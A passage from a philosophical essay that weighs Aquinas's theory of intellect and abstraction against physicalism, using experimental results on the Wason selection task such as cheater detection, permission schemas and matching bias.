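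God also made the things that people know. Aquinas says that a house is a true house if it matches the architect's plan, and a stone is a true stone if it matches the idea in God's mind. A human thought about the stone is true if it matches the stone. Since God made both the natures in the world and the power that grasps them, Aquinas has a reason to expect them to fit each other.

The God-given light may explain why people know anything at all, but it can't explain the results of the four-card test, because the student who solves the cassava puzzle has the same light when she gets the letters-and-numbers version wrong a few minutes later.

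### How an image could act on the intellect

Phantasms are in the brain, but Aquinas's intellect has no organ, so it is hard to explain how phantasms contribute to thought. *Abstraction and Intellection of Essences in the Latin Tradition* (Mora-Márquez, 2022) discusses this problem in the work of Aquinas's teacher Albert the Great and two later philosophers. Most authors of the time denied that anything material could act on something immaterial, so they had to find another link between a stone and the thought of a stone. The link also had to ensure that the thought wasn't right merely by luck.

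Aquinas answers that the phantasm acts on the intellect only as an instrument of the agent intellect. The agent intellect is the main cause of the concept, as a carpenter who uses a saw is the main cause of a bench. The intellect acquires a new form, which is like the one in the phantasm but without its particular conditions. Aquinas denies that a form travels from the imagination to the intellect as a body moves from one place to another.

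The saw analogy explains how an effect could be nobler than one of its causes, since a saw helps make a bench that it could not design. But the agent intellect is the same whether someone is looking at a stone or a dog, so the phantasm must determine which concept they form. A saw shapes a bench by cutting wood, and the saw and the wood are both bodies. Aquinas doesn't say what the phantasm does to the intellect that corresponds to cutting.

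Cory, in *Assimilation and Aboutness*, thinks that modern readers misunderstand the likeness of a fern in the intellect because they picture the mind as an inner viewer that needs to make contact with something. In her view, Aquinas means a form that, like any other, makes whatever receives it resemble its cause, not an inner picture that stands in for the fern. A poker in a fire becomes hot like the fire without inspecting its own heat. Likewise, the intellect can receive the fern's likeness without an inner viewer to look at it. But a fire heats a poker by acting on it, and Cory sets aside the question of how bodies could act on an immaterial mind.

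A Thomist can add that imagining and understanding are two powers of one soul, so a single person does both. This makes the problem seem less like one of communication between separate beings, but it doesn't explain how an image in the brain can determine a thought. Princess Elisabeth raised the reverse problem when she asked how a thought could move an arm, and the unity of the person doesn't answer her question either. Physicalists avoid this difficulty because they take both the image and the concept to be brain states, but they still have to explain what makes one of those states a concept.

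### Abstract thoughts and particular things

Even if the intellect can form abstract concepts, it isn't obvious how they could be true of a world in which everything is particular. Aquinas considers the objection that we understand a thing falsely if we understand it differently from how it is. He replies that we can think about an apple's colour without thinking about the apple. We would be wrong only if we judged that the colour existed apart from any apple or other body.

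Pasnau regards this as only a first step. Leaving things out is harmless, but the concept of humanity is universal while each person's humanity is particular, so the intellect seems to have also changed something. He suggests that for Aquinas, universality belongs to how the intellect uses the concept, not to what the concept represents. In "she fears her father", the fear is her attitude and her father is what it is about. Likewise, the concept is about human nature, and the intellect applies it to everyone. What the concept represents can then match what each human being has.

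Pasnau gives two example sentences, "Anna is a human being" and "Tommy is a human being". The words "human being" have the same meaning in both, but stand for Anna in one and Tommy in the other. Each sentence is true because the person it is about has a human nature, and their natures only need to be alike.

But Pasnau finds no account in Aquinas of what that likeness is. If someone asks what a man has in common with a bear, Aquinas can point out that both sense and take in food. He infers that their souls share something that explains this, but he can't describe it.

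The senses also present colours, shapes and movements, not essences. Aquinas answers that people use outward signs to pick out a nature they don't know. His own example is the Latin word for stone, *lapis*, which he thought came from stones hurting the foot. A better one is "life". People recognise living things by the way they move themselves, but something lying still can be alive, because "life" means the underlying nature that makes such movement possible.

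This is a good account of how people can say true things about what they don't fully understand, and a physicalist could accept most of it. People could talk about water before they knew any chemistry, because its look and taste were reliable signs of what it was. The account works if the world contains real kinds and their outward signs are reliable. Neither condition depends on whether the speaker has an immaterial intellect.

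### Whether immateriality makes judgements more reliable

Aquinas himself believed in immaterial beings that make mistakes. In question 58 of the *Summa*, he says that demons can be wrong about what goes beyond nature. A demon who sees a dead man, for instance, may judge that he will not rise again. Aquinas thought angels and demons are never wrong about the natural world, but he attributed this to how they know it. They receive their concepts from God and see at once everything that belongs to a thing's nature, without the combining, dividing and reasoning that human beings need.

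A Thomist may reply that only an immaterial intellect can make universal judgements, so immateriality is necessary for knowing universal truths. Even if that is right, immateriality is just as necessary for believing universal falsehoods, so having an immaterial intellect doesn't make someone's universal judgements likely to be true.

In Aquinas's account, two other things make true judgements likely. One is the likeness between the form in the mind and the form in the thing, which depends on the thing's having caused the concept in the right way. A physicalist can say much the same about a brain state that stones cause and that guides how a person deals with them. The other is God's design, which could make a thinking brain just as reliable. Aquinas could therefore have explained reliability in nearly the same way if he had thought that the brain was the organ of thought.

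### Thomist explanations of the card results

Wason's students know what vowels and even numbers are, so on Aquinas's account they go wrong in reasoning from the rule to the cards. A Thomist can suggest misleading images, haste and habit as causes.

The rule's words call up images of vowels and even numbers, which may draw attention to A and 4 and away from 7. In the bar version, a 16-year-old with a beer is easy to picture. Aquinas thought examples help students because they supply phantasms, so he might have expected the beer puzzle to be easier. But if mental images made the difference, any familiar, easily pictured subject should help, and most don't. Cosmides counted 19 earlier experiments with everyday rules that did not involve earning a benefit, on subjects such as food and travel. Fourteen found no improvement over letters and numbers, and two found only a weak one. The 16 experiments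 whose rules did involve earning a benefit all found a substantial improvement. A tattooed man eating cassava is also as easy to picture in one of her stories as in the other.

Haste doesn't explain the difference either. Cosmides told her students to take as long as they liked. Most finished in about ten minutes, so they may have hurried, but there is no reason to think they hurried only on the puzzles they got wrong.

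The explanation from habit has some support. British post offices used to charge more for sealed envelopes, and Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes an experiment that used a puzzle about this rule. The puzzle was easier for older British people, who remembered the rule, but not for younger ones. Americans did no better with it than with letters and numbers. However, habit does not easily explain the Harvard students' results, because none of them had ever checked whether cassava eaters had tattoos.

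A Thomist has a better explanation in the cogitative power, the human counterpart of the sheep's power to recognise an enemy. A power that detects harm might well detect cheats, and so direct attention to the man who eats cassava without a tattoo. This fits the results, although it is an explanation after the fact. It also creates a problem for the Thomist. Aquinas regards the cogitative power as bodily, so people would do well at the puzzle when the brain helps, and badly when they have to rely on the intellect's own grasp of "if" and "then".

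### Physicalist explanations and their predictions

Psychologists have proposed at least 15 theories of the task, a number that Ragni and colleagues call embarrassing. One of the simplest is that people choose the cards that the rule mentions, which the psychologist Jonathan Evans called matching bias. If people only match, they should get the right answer when the rule is that if there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other, because A and 3 are then the cards that could break it. *The Wason selection task* (2012), a blog post, reports that people have a strong tendency to choose these cards. But matching can't explain the bar version of the task, where the rule mentions beer and being over 19 but most people choose the 16-year-old.

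Cosmides started from evolutionary biology. Exchanging favours benefits an animal only if it can tell when others take a favour without returning it, so she argued that natural selection must have given people a way of detecting cheats. She already knew about the beer results, so her theory did not predict those, but it did predict that people would do well with unfamiliar exchanges and make a particular mistake. Suppose the cassava rule is reversed, so that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. Logically, the men to check are now the one with a tattoo and the one who isn't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats will still check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides reports that all eight of her critical tests, including those on reversed rules, favoured her theory. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) confirmed, in a series of experiments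 with 760 people, that rules about exchange make the puzzle easier.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought instead that people learn from experience how permission works, and apply this to any rule about what someone must do before being allowed to do something else. In 1985 they tested a rule with no story, which said only that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P. With this rule, 61% of people chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the permission puzzle also restated the rule in other words, which may have helped. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied by questioning whether the law about beer is an exchange at all. Her theory treats being old enough as a cost that a 16-year-old has failed to pay, which is an odd way to describe being too young to drink.

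Cosmides's theory made the more impressive prediction, because it specified which wrong answer people would give. But physicalism alone predicts none of this, since a brain could have been equally good at all versions of the puzzle, as a simple computer program is. A Thomist could also accept either theory as a description of the cogitative power. The intellect itself contributes nothing to the predictions, however, and this counts against the Thomist account. Even language models, which Thomists don't credit with an intellect, have done better on some subjects than on others in the same kind of task.

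The results are also awkward for Ross's view that people reason by forms that hold for any subject. Someone who chooses beer and 16 seems to be using a valid form. But the mistakes with reversed rules suggest that many people are looking for cheats, which happens to give the valid answer in the bar. If they had grasped the general form there, it is hard to see why they would not recognise it in the letters and numbers.

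A Thomist can point out that people can see their mistake. The handout tells readers who doubt the answer to imagine finding an E on the back of the 7, which would make the rule plainly false. The example doesn't involve a cheat, and someone who understands it can apply the same reasoning to cards with any letters and numbers. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people grasp general rules, and it resembles what Hume's thinker does with triangles.

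Physicalists also have a description of this ability. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, quotes a later summary by Ragni and colleagues, who hold that intuition selects the cards that fit the rule, while deliberation selects possible counterexamples. Their program works this way and fits the results of the 228 experiments well. But to fit those results, they set the probability that someone will look only for counterexamples, so the program doesn't explain why people look for a counterexample when they see a 16-year-old in a bar but usually don't when they see a 7 on a table.
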